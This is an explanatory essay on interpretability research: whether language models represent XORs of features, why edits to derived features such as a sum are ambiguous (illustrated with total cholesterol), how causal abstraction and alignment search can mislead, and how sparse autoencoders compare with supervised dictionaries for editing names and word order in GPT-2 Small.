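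If basic features were generally more salient than derived ones, researchers could use salience to find a model's basis. Marks found it odd that a model would track which features are basic and write the others more weakly. Shah thought the model wouldn't need to track this deliberately. Training would give useful features larger weights because they reduce the loss more, while accidental features would be weak by default. On this view, salience measures usefulness, so a very useful derived feature should be as salient as a basic one.

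### How many XORs could there be?

If a model represented every XOR of two features, then every XOR of those results, and so on, the number of features would grow exponentially. Thirty basic features would give over a billion combinations. A commenter proved that this strongest version of the claim is impossible for large sets. Reading every XOR of n features with linear probes requires roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions, by a theorem of Forster about the signs of matrix entries. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, too few for all the XORs of 25 features if every combination of those features can occur. But 25 features have only 300 pairs, so the proof doesn't rule out a model representing the XOR of every pair.

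Shah expected XORs to become rarer and weaker as they involve more features. Marks thought this would be hard to explain if models compute XORs because they are useful. The XOR of "true" and "banana" is already useless, so a model that computes it must be following some general rule such as "compute lots of XORs", and it isn't clear why that rule would stop at pairs. Shah suggested a narrower rule, "XOR every feature with 'not'", which could help a model handle negation and wouldn't produce XORs of many features. Marks found this sensible but pointed out that it doesn't explain why a model would compute the XOR of "true" and "banana".

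### By-product, interference or preparation

The simplest explanation is that many layers of nonlinear computation leave some direction that separates the XOR classes by chance. Marks thought the copy with shuffled weights ruled this out, since it has as many layers. A commenter objected that random weights are a poor comparison, because training favours general representations that make many properties easy to read. If the chance explanation is right, XOR probes should do worse in earlier layers.

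Fabien Roger passed vectors of ones and minus ones through ten random layers. XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Language models also repeat information this way, but perhaps not enough to make XORs readable.

Marks favored a different kind of by-product as the explanation. Computing "first name Michael AND last name Jordan" is useful to a model because it identifies a famous person, and this conjunction makes the XOR of the two names readable. "Alice" and "not" have no such meaning together, but many useful features might each correlate slightly with their conjunction, and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks was uneasy about this explanation because near-perfect accuracy would require either very many such features or a few very clean ones.

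Interference could provide the signal more directly. An attention head, which copies information between positions in a text, has a fixed amount of attention to divide. If the same head copies both "Alice" and "not" to the full stop, it may copy each a little more weakly than it would alone. Suppose this leaves a trace of 0.1 along a third direction only when both features are present. A probe can then compute XOR as a + b minus 20 times the trace. This works as long as the noise in the trace is well below 0.1, even though the model never computed XOR as a step towards anything. The commenter who proposed interference expected XORs to have small separations and to appear in small models too.

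The writer Gwern suggested that early layers might compute many XORs before it is clear which ones a prompt will require, so that later layers can select from them. If so, XORs without a clear use should disappear in models trained to be sparse or to reach a very low loss, and deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Nobody in the discussion reported testing either prediction.

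The replications were weaker than the original. One reader used a different, internal model and the XOR of "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each part scored above 90%, but the XOR probe's score varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. The reader reported low confidence in these results. In someone else's test on Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, the XOR probe beat 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. These results don't refute Marks, who used different models and features, but they make it unlikely that every pair of readable features has a clearly readable XOR. Another commenter guessed that models mainly mix their most salient features, which would favour single words such as "Alice" over the sentiment of a whole review.

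### XOR in a network trained on AND

In *Compressed Computation*, the main follow-up from 2025 and 2026, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network with a layer of 1,000 neurons to make the AND of every pair of 100 inputs readable, with three inputs active at a time. That is too few neurons for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own, and training produced a layer in which every neuron contributes to every answer.

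Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, so there are four kinds of neuron for any two inputs a and b. The table shows their outputs in a simplified case with an offset of 0.05 and no other active inputs, followed by the weights needed to read three different functions from those outputs.

| Weights on a, b | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | To read AND | To read a | To read XOR |
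|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 6.67 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2.67 | −13.33 |

The paper's formula for reading a has the middle two weights swapped, so it reads b instead. For "only a", the XOR readout gives 0.15 × 6.67, or 1. For "both", it gives 0. So XOR can be read from the network even though the network was trained only on AND.

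But a probe needs larger weights to read XOR than to read *a*. The squares of the weights add up to about 267 for XOR and 46 for *a*. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so Newgas expects a probe to learn *a* rather than XOR when both fit the training data. For some versions of the network, penalising absolute values instead of squares can reverse this.

One can test transfer with one neuron of each kind. A probe for a, trained only on cases where b is absent, can use the "only a" column minus the "neither" column as its weights, which gives 0.1, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05. Its output is 0.005 for "neither" and 0.03 for "only a", so the threshold is the midpoint, 0.0175. When b is present, the output is 0.0075 without a and 0.025 with a, both still on the correct sides. In the trained network, about three quarters of the weights are positive, and with that mix "only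 b" falls barely below the threshold. So the by-product explanation allows XOR to be readable and probes to transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that they transfer well.

Newgas also found similar readouts when the first layer kept its random starting weights. This seems to conflict with Marks's result from the shuffled copy of LLaMA. But the toy neurons receive their inputs directly, while in the shuffled LLaMA the name and the "not" had to reach the full stop through many layers of scrambled computation, which may have obscured the signal. The toy result shows how XORs could arise by accident, but not that they arise this way in language models.

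### Truth as an XOR

The dispute began with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a model's representation of truth without using labels. For example, it makes a contrast pair from two copies of a film review, one ending with the claim that the review is positive and the other with the claim that it is negative. Exactly one claim is true, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two copies opposite values.

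Shah's example of truth as an XOR of two sentiments comes from this setup. CCS was based on the idea that truth is nonetheless a basic feature. If it is, a model may give truth its own salient direction and use it in many later computations, but we can't determine whether this happens from the formula for computing truth from the two sentiments.

Other XORs can also satisfy CCS. Suppose an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", is added to both copies in every pair. The claimed sentiment changes within each pair but the added word doesn't, so the XOR of the two also changes. CCS subtracts the average activation of the "positive" copies from those copies, and does the same for the "negative" copies. This removes the direction for the claim but leaves the XOR. In experiments by Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, CCS sometimes found such an XOR instead of truth. Shah expected that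 a probe trained only on "banana" examples after this subtraction would score close to 0% on "shed" examples, where the XOR has the opposite relation to the claim.

Marks had also doubted that the small models in the original CCS work could understand its prompts. Readable XORs could explain their good results, because a probe could do well by checking whether exactly one of "great" and "positive" is present, without any general notion of truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the success of linear truth probes that a model determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true. That is possible, but a combination of word cues can produce the same accuracy on some datasets. Simple cues were not enough for Marks's city statements, since a probe could not read truth from the shuffled copy.

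### Accuracy and use

Probe accuracy also doesn't measure differences in salience. Marks's probes read both "not" and its XOR with "Alice" almost perfectly, though "not" lay along the first principal component and the XOR only appeared several components later. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues more generally that comparing the accuracies of two ordinary probes can't establish the relative importance of the features they read. It proposes a probe that instead reconstructs activations from features.

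Information that a probe can read may not be available to the model when it answers a question. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) compares probes with direct questions about the properties of optimisation problems. The probes recovered properties that the models failed to report reliably, but the paper does not treat this as evidence for or against comprehension. A failed probe can also mislead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces failed but succeeded once researchers described the colours relative to the player.

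No 2025 or 2026 test on a language model appears to have settled how common readable XORs are or where they come from. A model also may not use an XOR that a probe can read. Marks only read the activations. To find out whether LLaMA-2-13B uses "Alice XOR not", one would have to change the activation along the direction for that XOR, leave "Alice" and "not" alone, and see whether the output changes.

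## Total cholesterol: changing a sum without fixing its parts

An instruction to lower total cholesterol is incomplete because it doesn't specify which fraction to lower. An instruction to change a sum in a network's activations can be incomplete in the same way. Philosophers and statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone edited language models, and cholesterol is their usual example.

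### An ambiguous manipulation

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Diets differ in how much they lower each kind, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's new value doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

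Take a patient with an HDL of 50 and an LDL of 150, and suppose that risk equals 2 × LDL − HDL. (The numbers and the formula are invented.) There are many ways to lower the total by 30:

| Change | HDL | LDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Only LDL falls | 50 | 120 | 170 | 190 |
| Only HDL falls | 20 | 150 | 170 | 280 |
| Both fall by 15 | 35 | 135 | 170 | 235 |

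Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities instead. In their example, HDL and LDL are each high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting someone's total to medium could make heart disease much more or much less likely. Observing people whose total is already medium doesn't show which would happen. About 61% of them have heart disease, but only because high LDL is more common than high HDL in this population.

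Spirtes and Scheines think one could honestly report both probabilities, average them using a prior, or answer "can't tell". Reporting only one would be misleading, but they point out that a randomised trial does this. A trial of one drug measures the effect of that drug's mix of changes, and the results don't show that another drug could have the opposite effect with the same total cholesterol. An activation edit has the same limitation. If adding one vector raises a feature and changes the output, another vector that raises the feature by the same amount may change the output differently.

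Spirtes and Scheines present their example as hypothetical, but *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes real experiments with diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced the disease.

### Raising a sum in an activation

Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (x₁, x₂), and the derived feature is their sum, t = x₁ + x₂. Adding any vector whose entries sum to 1 raises t by 1. The last column below shows the effect on a later component that computes −x₁ + 2x₂, the risk formula with x₁ as HDL and x₂ as LDL.

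| Held fixed | Vector added | Change in t | Change in −x₁ + 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0, 1) | +1 | +2 |
| x₂ | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | (½, ½) | +1 | +½ |

The shortest vector that raises t by 1 is (½, ½), with a length of 0.71. A researcher steering along the direction of a probe for t, which is (1, 1), would add the same vector. This edit keeps the difference between the entries fixed, just as the other edits keep one entry fixed, so it is no more neutral than they are. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, suggests that a real drug might change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between the two kinds the same.

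The smallest edit also depends on the scale of the entries. Suppose we store 2x₁ instead of x₁ and halve the weights applied to this entry. The network still computes the same outputs, but the smallest edit now raises x₁ by 0.2 and x₂ by 0.8.

"Change t and hold the rest fixed" therefore does not define an edit until someone specifies the rest. For any number c, adding (c, 1 − c) to (x₁, x₂) raises t by 1 and leaves (1 − c)x₁ − cx₂ unchanged, so every vector that raises t by 1 is correct for some choice of what to hold fixed. "Add the vector (½, ½)" specifies a single edit. Someone who describes activations by x₁ and t would write that edit as (½, 1), but later layers would receive the same activation.

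A probe doesn't resolve the ambiguity because it specifies how to read t but not how to change it. An SAE does give each latent a direction to add, but this direction comes from the SAE's training and not from how the network uses t. (The parent and child features of the first-letter example have a similar problem, since the same activations are compatible with many directions for the child.)

Spirtes shows that the problem is symmetrical. He describes two particles by their positions, p and q, and then by C = 2p + q and D = p + 2q. If p is 2 and q is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, from 2 to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. But lowering only C, from 7 to 4, moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4. Whether an action changes one variable or two depends on which variables we use to describe the particles.

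One might object that p and q are the real variables, because the particles are in different places and someone can push one without touching the other. Spirtes replies that scientists study many variables that aren't separated in space, such as a country's GDP and its inflation rate. Neurons are more like the particles, since one can set each entry of an activation separately. But the features researchers want to edit usually lie along other directions.

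### When the ambiguity disappears

Suppose all later computation depends on the activation only through t, so that the output is g(x₁ + x₂) for some function g. After any of these edits, the output is

g((x₁ + c) + (x₂ + 1 − c)) = g(t + 1)

Because c cancels, all the edits have the same effect, and nobody needs to decide what to hold fixed. A feature that passes the test for being read as one quantity therefore also passes the editing test.

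In one version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whenever total cholesterol is medium, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. So setting the total to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous. An edit to a derived feature can likewise have a determinate effect on one output of a network and an ambiguous effect on another.

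A simple check is to add (1, −1) to (x₁, x₂), which leaves t unchanged. If the output changes, it depends on more than t. In most causal systems, it would be a surprising coincidence for the output to stay exactly the same. Spirtes and Scheines note that faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference, rules this out, and they relax the assumption to allow such cases. In a neural network, a nearly unchanged output may not be a coincidence, because training could give x₁ and x₂ nearly equal weights if only their sum is useful.

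The ambiguity also disappears if the network gives t its own direction. Suppose the activation is (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₃ = x₁ + x₂ on every normal input. As with the stored "blue square" in the toy network, an edit to x₃ alone is fully determinate but produces an activation that no input does, because x₃ no longer equals the sum. For the patient above, lowering the stored total by 30 changes (50, 150, 200) to (50, 150, 170). Later components might compute the same quantities in different ways:

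| Quantity | Computed as | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | x₃ | 200 | 170 |
| Total | x₁ + x₂ | 200 | 200 |
| LDL | x₂ | 150 | 150 |
| LDL | x₃ − x₁ | 150 | 120 |

A component that computes risk from the stored LDL still gets 250, but one that computes LDL by subtraction gets 190, as if LDL itself had fallen. The two components are indistinguishable on normal inputs.

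### Causal models with constraints

A causal model has an equation for each variable that gives its value from the values of its causes. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Standard causal models allow interventions on any combination of variables, but Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180. They therefore add constraints, which specify the combinations of values that are possible. (Their full example includes a third kind of cholesterol, VLDL, but two are enough to show how the method works.)

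Suppose diet determines HDL and LDL, and a constraint makes the total equal to their sum. Setting the total to 170 then has no solution, because the equations still give an HDL of 50 and an LDL of 150. Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation called disconnecting, which removes a variable's equation and leaves its value to the constraint. The result depends on which variables one disconnects:

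- If only LDL is disconnected, it falls to 120 and risk is 190.
- If only HDL is disconnected, it falls to 20 and risk is 280.
- If both are disconnected, they can take any values that add up to 170. If neither can be negative, risk can be anywhere from −170 to 340.

The last case is what Spirtes and Scheines call an ambiguous manipulation. The notation requires the researcher to state which variables will adjust to accommodate the change.

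Beckers and colleagues apply the same method to a point in a plane, described either by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose we change the horizontal coordinate of the point (3, 4) to 4. Keeping the vertical coordinate fixed gives (4, 4), keeping the angle fixed gives about (4, 5.33), and keeping the distance fixed at 5 gives (4, 3). The same choice of what to keep fixed would arise for the days of the week, which some language models represent on a circle. If the circle is centred on the origin, only an edit that keeps the distance fixed leaves the point on the circle.

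In the network that stores only x₁ and x₂, t = x₁ + x₂ by definition, so no edit can break the equality. In the network that also stores x₃, x₃ = x₁ + x₂ only because earlier layers compute it that way, so researchers can easily break the equality by editing x₃. A causal model that treated this second equality as a strict constraint would rule out that edit.

The philosopher James Woodward requires the variables in a causal model to be independently fixable, meaning that it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while the others keep theirs. Beckers and colleagues consider their framework to be in many ways a formal version of his informal suggestions. In the network with two entries, any two of x₁, x₂ and t meet Woodward's requirement, but all three together do not. The requirement therefore rules out t as a third variable, but it doesn't determine whether to pair t with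 x₁ or with x₂, and so what to hold fixed. In the network with three entries, whether the entries meet the requirement depends on what "possible" means, because an edit can set all three independently but no input can.

### When can one intervene on a high-level variable?

The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a simple model, such as an algorithm, correctly describes the effects of interventions on a more detailed system, such as a neural network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

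τ(Run(L after edit i)) = Run(H after edit ω(i))

Here L is the detailed model (the network) and H is the simple one (the algorithm). The function τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates edits to L into edits to H. Editing L and then translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the edit and running H with it.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed values may map to the same high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. For a derived feature such as t, this amounts to testing whether it is read as one quantity. Total cholesterol violates the condition. Lowering LDL and lowering HDL both translate into "set the total to 170", but they lead to risks of 190 and 280, and the simple model can give only one answer.

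To allow high-level interventions even when this condition fails, Xia and Bareinboim interpret each one as a random choice among the detailed interventions that would produce it. In their example, insurers accept 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under another. The two plans are equally common, so choosing a cheap plan at random gives an acceptance rate of 50%, which neither plan has. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures how much the high-level and detailed models disagree, using either the largest or the expected disagreement across the detailed versions of an intervention.

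If half of a group of patients lower only their LDL by 30 and the other half lower only their HDL by 30, the average risk is 235. That is a good prediction for the group but wrong by 45 for every patient. Averages could help someone predict the results of many edits, but they don't determine the result of any single edit.

Researchers often test for causal abstraction in neural networks with distributed alignment search (DAS):

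1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two of four objects are the same.
2. Learn a rotation of the activation space, so that a few of the new coordinates represent this variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs and copy those coordinates from one run into the other.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the output of the algorithm after the same swap.

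The share of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that they used a rotation to find the intended algorithm in a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. Earlier attempts to match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual neurons had failed.

A rotation also determines what to hold fixed. If one new coordinate lies along (1, 1), the other must lie along (1, −1), so swapping the first changes t and preserves x₁ − x₂. A more general linear map need not keep its coordinates at right angles, so what it holds fixed can be chosen to fit a claim about t. Suppose someone claims that each extra unit of t changes risk by k, and proposes an algorithm that computes risk correctly by adding kt to a remainder computed from x₁ and x₂. Adding (c, 1 − c) to (x₁, x₂) raises t by 1 and changes the risk, −x₁ + 2x₂, by 2 − 3c, so choosing c = (2 − k)/3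 makes every swap match the algorithm. For k = 5, c is −1 and the edit is (−1, 2), which raises risk by 5. With other values of c, the same method could "confirm" that t has no effect or that it lowers risk.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out more generally that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that an abstraction can satisfy a strict formal definition and still turn a model that is valid for interventions into one that isn't.

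### Any algorithm in any network

The problem gets worse if the map can be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with an unrestricted invertible map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
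- Some activation at each layer can produce any desired output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, if every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the inputs, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and supply an activation that produces this output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

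Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, they matched it almost perfectly only to the fully trained version of the largest model, so restricting the maps to linear ones helped distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

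Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. Even a strange map gives researchers control over the network, which in their view is enough for a minimal sense of "implementing" an algorithm. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging whether the two items in each pair are the same, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. A map that works only for the shapes and faces already tested gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs.

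Geiger and colleagues also say that the necessary maps were too hard to learn in the experiments, but this is true for only one algorithm, which copies its first input. Maps of the same kind fit other algorithms almost perfectly and worked on held-out examples, though these came from the same kind of data as the training examples and so don't test the broader generalisation that Geiger and colleagues have in mind. Requiring maps to generalise is sensible, but ordinary test accuracy isn't enough to show that they do.

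### Spurious features under linear maps

Restricting the map to rotations or linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the model's output. Yet swapping the values along a single direction between two runs can make it seem that gender controls the verb.

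For example, suppose the gender neuron is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and a second entry is −½ for singular and ½ for plural. A sentence about one man has the activation (−1, −½), and a sentence about one woman has (1, −½). Swapping the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (1, 1), giving (0, ½). The second entry is now plural, so the model outputs "are", even though both sentences had singular subjects. The difference in gender alone determined how far the swap moved the activation.

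This resembles the earlier finding that patching along a subspace can have the intended effect even if the model doesn't ordinarily store the information there. Other researchers replied that using parts of the activation space that the model normally ignores isn't necessarily a problem. But in the new examples, the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, and the edit connects that direction to an unrelated concept. Sutter and colleagues used a restricted class of linear maps, slightly more general than rotations, to find such features in pretrained models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model's computation.

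In the toy model, making each part of the edit separately exposes the spurious feature. Changing the gender neuron alone has no effect, while changing the other entry alone changes the verb. This check is harder in a real model, where few directions have no effect at all, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to define when two directions operate independently. The check also works for the edit (−1, 2), which seemed to show that each unit of total cholesterol adds 5 to the risk. Lowering x₁ by 1 adds 1 and raising x₂ by 2 adds 4, so the two parts account for the whole effect with no separate contribution from the total.

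## Names and positions in a sentence: edits compared across dictionaries

Researchers can judge an edit more easily when they already know roughly how the network does the task. One well-studied task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the recipient, and John, whose name appears twice, is the giver. A sentence can also name the giver first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store". Three attributes therefore describe each sentence: the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which they first appear.

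In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads detect which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it works as a signal to ignore that name. Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

### A dictionary built from chosen attributes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these attributes to build what they call a supervised dictionary, and compared its edits with those of SAEs. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. The other attributes cancel out because the dataset varies them independently. An activation is then approximately

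x ≈ m + d(recipient: Mary) + d(giver: John) + d(order: recipient first)

where m is the overall average. To change the recipient to Anna, one adds d(recipient: Anna) − d(recipient: Mary), which leaves the giver and the order fixed.

To score this edit, the researchers also ran the model on the sentence with Anna in Mary's place and copied the activations from that run into the run on the original sentence. The edit counts as accurate if the model predicts the same next word as it does with the copied activations. The researchers edited all the heads with a given role together, because a single head has only a small effect.

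In the paper's preprint of the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that supervised edits matched the real substitution more than 80% of the time at every location they tested. This result is weak evidence about edits to the giver's name, because the model often makes the matching prediction with no edit. It is stronger evidence about edits to the recipient's name and the order of the names.

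Later heads also appear to read the attributes separately. How strongly a name mover attends to a name depends on a dot product between two activations, one at the end of the sentence and one at the name. If both are sums of attribute directions, the dot product splits into one term for each pair of attributes. In a name mover in layer 10, the only clearly non-zero terms between attributes were those pairing giver with giver, order with order, and recipient with recipient.

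### Names and order, separate or joined

One could instead join each name to its position, with one direction for "Mary is the recipient and comes first" and another for "Mary is the recipient and comes second". These are conjunctions, like "blue square". The choice affects how many directions an edit has to replace:

| Edit | Separate attributes | Joined attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the recipient's name | 1 | 1 |
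| Change the giver's name | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the order | 1 | 2 |

The joined dictionary can match the separate one by adding half of the order direction to each name, and Makelov and colleagues found that it does roughly this. The separate dictionary's reconstructions explained 91% to 100% of the variance in the joined dictionary's, depending on the type of head and activation. If "Mary comes first" had a strong direction of its own in GPT-2, the joined dictionary would capture something that the separate one missed. So the conjunction seems to be mostly implicit here, and one can edit it through its parts.

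SAEs learned some of these conjunctions anyway. In the activations that name movers use to locate a name, Makelov and colleagues found latents for particular names in particular positions, even though the separate dictionary accounted for virtually all of the joined one there. This fits the earlier argument that a sparsity penalty can favour combinations even when the network doesn't need them.

A third description, with one attribute each for the first, second and third name in the sentence, approximated the model poorly. This may seem surprising because the three names determine everything else. But the order depends on whether the third name matches the first or the second:

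| First name | Second name | Third name | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | John | John | recipient first |
| John | Mary | Mary | recipient first |
| Mary | John | Mary | giver first |
| John | Mary | John | giver first |

With only two names, order is the exclusive-or of the first and third names, so adding separate directions for the names cannot produce it. Order is therefore a derived feature that GPT-2 computes and stores, and later attention heads read it as a separate quantity. It is the clearest case so far of a derived feature that works as a basic unit in a language model.

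### Editing the same attributes with an SAE

An SAE's latents have no labels showing which ones represent Mary, so Makelov and colleagues compared the latents active on the original sentence with those active on the sentence they wanted to imitate. A greedy search removed some of the first set and added some of the second, up to a fixed total, to bring the activation as close as possible to that of the imitated sentence. In a stricter version, they chose the latents that best identified the old and new values of the attribute.

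Counting the latents changed is not enough to show that an SAE separates the attributes. With 216 names, there are 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations of recipient, giver and order. A dictionary with a latent for each combination could make any edit by replacing one latent, but it would replace the whole description of the sentence each time. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If f is a latent's strength, d its direction and r the reconstruction without its constant offset, the latent's share is

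(fd · r) / ‖r‖²

and the shares add up to 1. If three attributes contribute equally along perpendicular directions, changing one of them removes a share of one third. The latent for a whole combination has a share of 1.

The preprint and the published paper reach different conclusions about SAEs. The preprint tested only ordinary SAEs and concluded that they fall short of supervised dictionaries. With SAEs trained on general web text, an edit often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. The published paper also tested two newer designs, gated SAEs and top-k SAEs (which keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths). Ordinary SAEs were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but the newer ones were competitive with it when an edit removed one latent and added one. They did best when the search could choose any active latents.

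However, Makelov and colleagues trained the newer SAEs only on sentences from this task, and they set the top-k SAEs to use three latents per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. These choices helped the newer SAEs considerably, but someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which sentences to train on or how many latents to use.

Two smaller tests gave mixed results. In one, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two latents of an ordinary SAE trained on the task matched the real substitution 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit. In the other, a small model trained on children's stories had to recall that a child loved both an animal and a sport. Editing the animal with the supervised dictionary made the new animal outrank the other animals in 73% of cases, compared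 with 77% for the real substitution. Top-k SAEs trained on the model's ordinary data couldn't match the supervised dictionary's effect, even when eight latents were changed.

### Missing names and needless splits

Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss an attribute the model uses. The layer-10 name mover's activation at the end of the sentence represents both names, and removing either one changes the model's preference between them by about the same amount. But across a wide range of settings, SAEs trained on this activation never had latents for more than 22 of the 216 names as givers, while under the best settings they had latents for about 85% of the names as recipients.

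Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion and think it happens partly because the recipient directions are slightly longer than the giver directions. When they subtracted a growing fraction of the recipient directions from the activations, the SAEs found more of the givers. Leaving out a feature of strength s adds about s² to the squared error, so representing a large feature reduces the error more than representing a small one. The squared error doesn't measure how much each feature affects the model's output. An editor using such a dictionary would have no good latent for most givers, even though the model uses the information.

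SAEs also had the opposite problem, over-splitting. They often used ten or more latents for order, which has only two values. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same order, and these sets mostly didn't overlap and had no clear meaning. By contrast, the separate latents for "l" and "L" in the first-letter example corresponded to a recognisable difference. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other data split order in similar ways more often than chance would predict.

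A toy model shows how the training objective can produce such splits. Its activations form two clouds in 100 dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Two latents are enough to identify a point's cloud, but Makelov and colleagues constructed an SAE with 1,000 partly random latents that had a lower total loss than the two-latent SAE at every penalty they tried. The average squared length of an activation is 104, and two latents along the line between the centres leave at least 99 of it unexplained. Extra latents can reconstruct some of this noise.

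Names had a similar problem. One latent was active for 23 recipients, including Elijah, Emily and Andrew, while another was active only for Ashley. If every latent covers several names, the sum of a few latents can still identify Mary, but changing Mary to Anna means changing several latents. Makelov and colleagues point out that such a dictionary may still be useful for editing, so their main test doesn't require latents to match the chosen attributes.

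### A successful edit through a dormant pathway

An accurate edit also doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses the edited direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, an earlier paper by Makelov, Lange, Nanda and Atticus Geiger, explains how a direction can combine two unrelated parts. The disconnected part differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers, while the dormant part could affect later layers but hardly varies on normal inputs.

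Suppose the first entry of an activation is disconnected and the second is dormant. A sentence with the recipient first has the activation (1, 0), and one with the giver first has (−1, 0). Patching along the diagonal (1, 1) from the giver-first sentence into the recipient-first one adds (−1, −1) and gives (0, −1). The dormant entry is now active and may change the output exactly as intended. Patching either entry alone would not change the output, because later layers ignore the first entry and the second is 0 in both sentences.

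The paper found such a direction in GPT-2 Small by using distributed alignment search to look for the order of the names. The search covered two places in layer 8: the neurons of its MLP (the part of the layer that processes each position separately) and the residual stream, which is the running total of all layers' outputs so far. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's average preference for the correct name, and how often it changed the prediction to the other name. (The paper's caption describes the middle column's scale the other way round, but a part with no effect on the output scores 0%.)

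| What is patched | Preference reduced by | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

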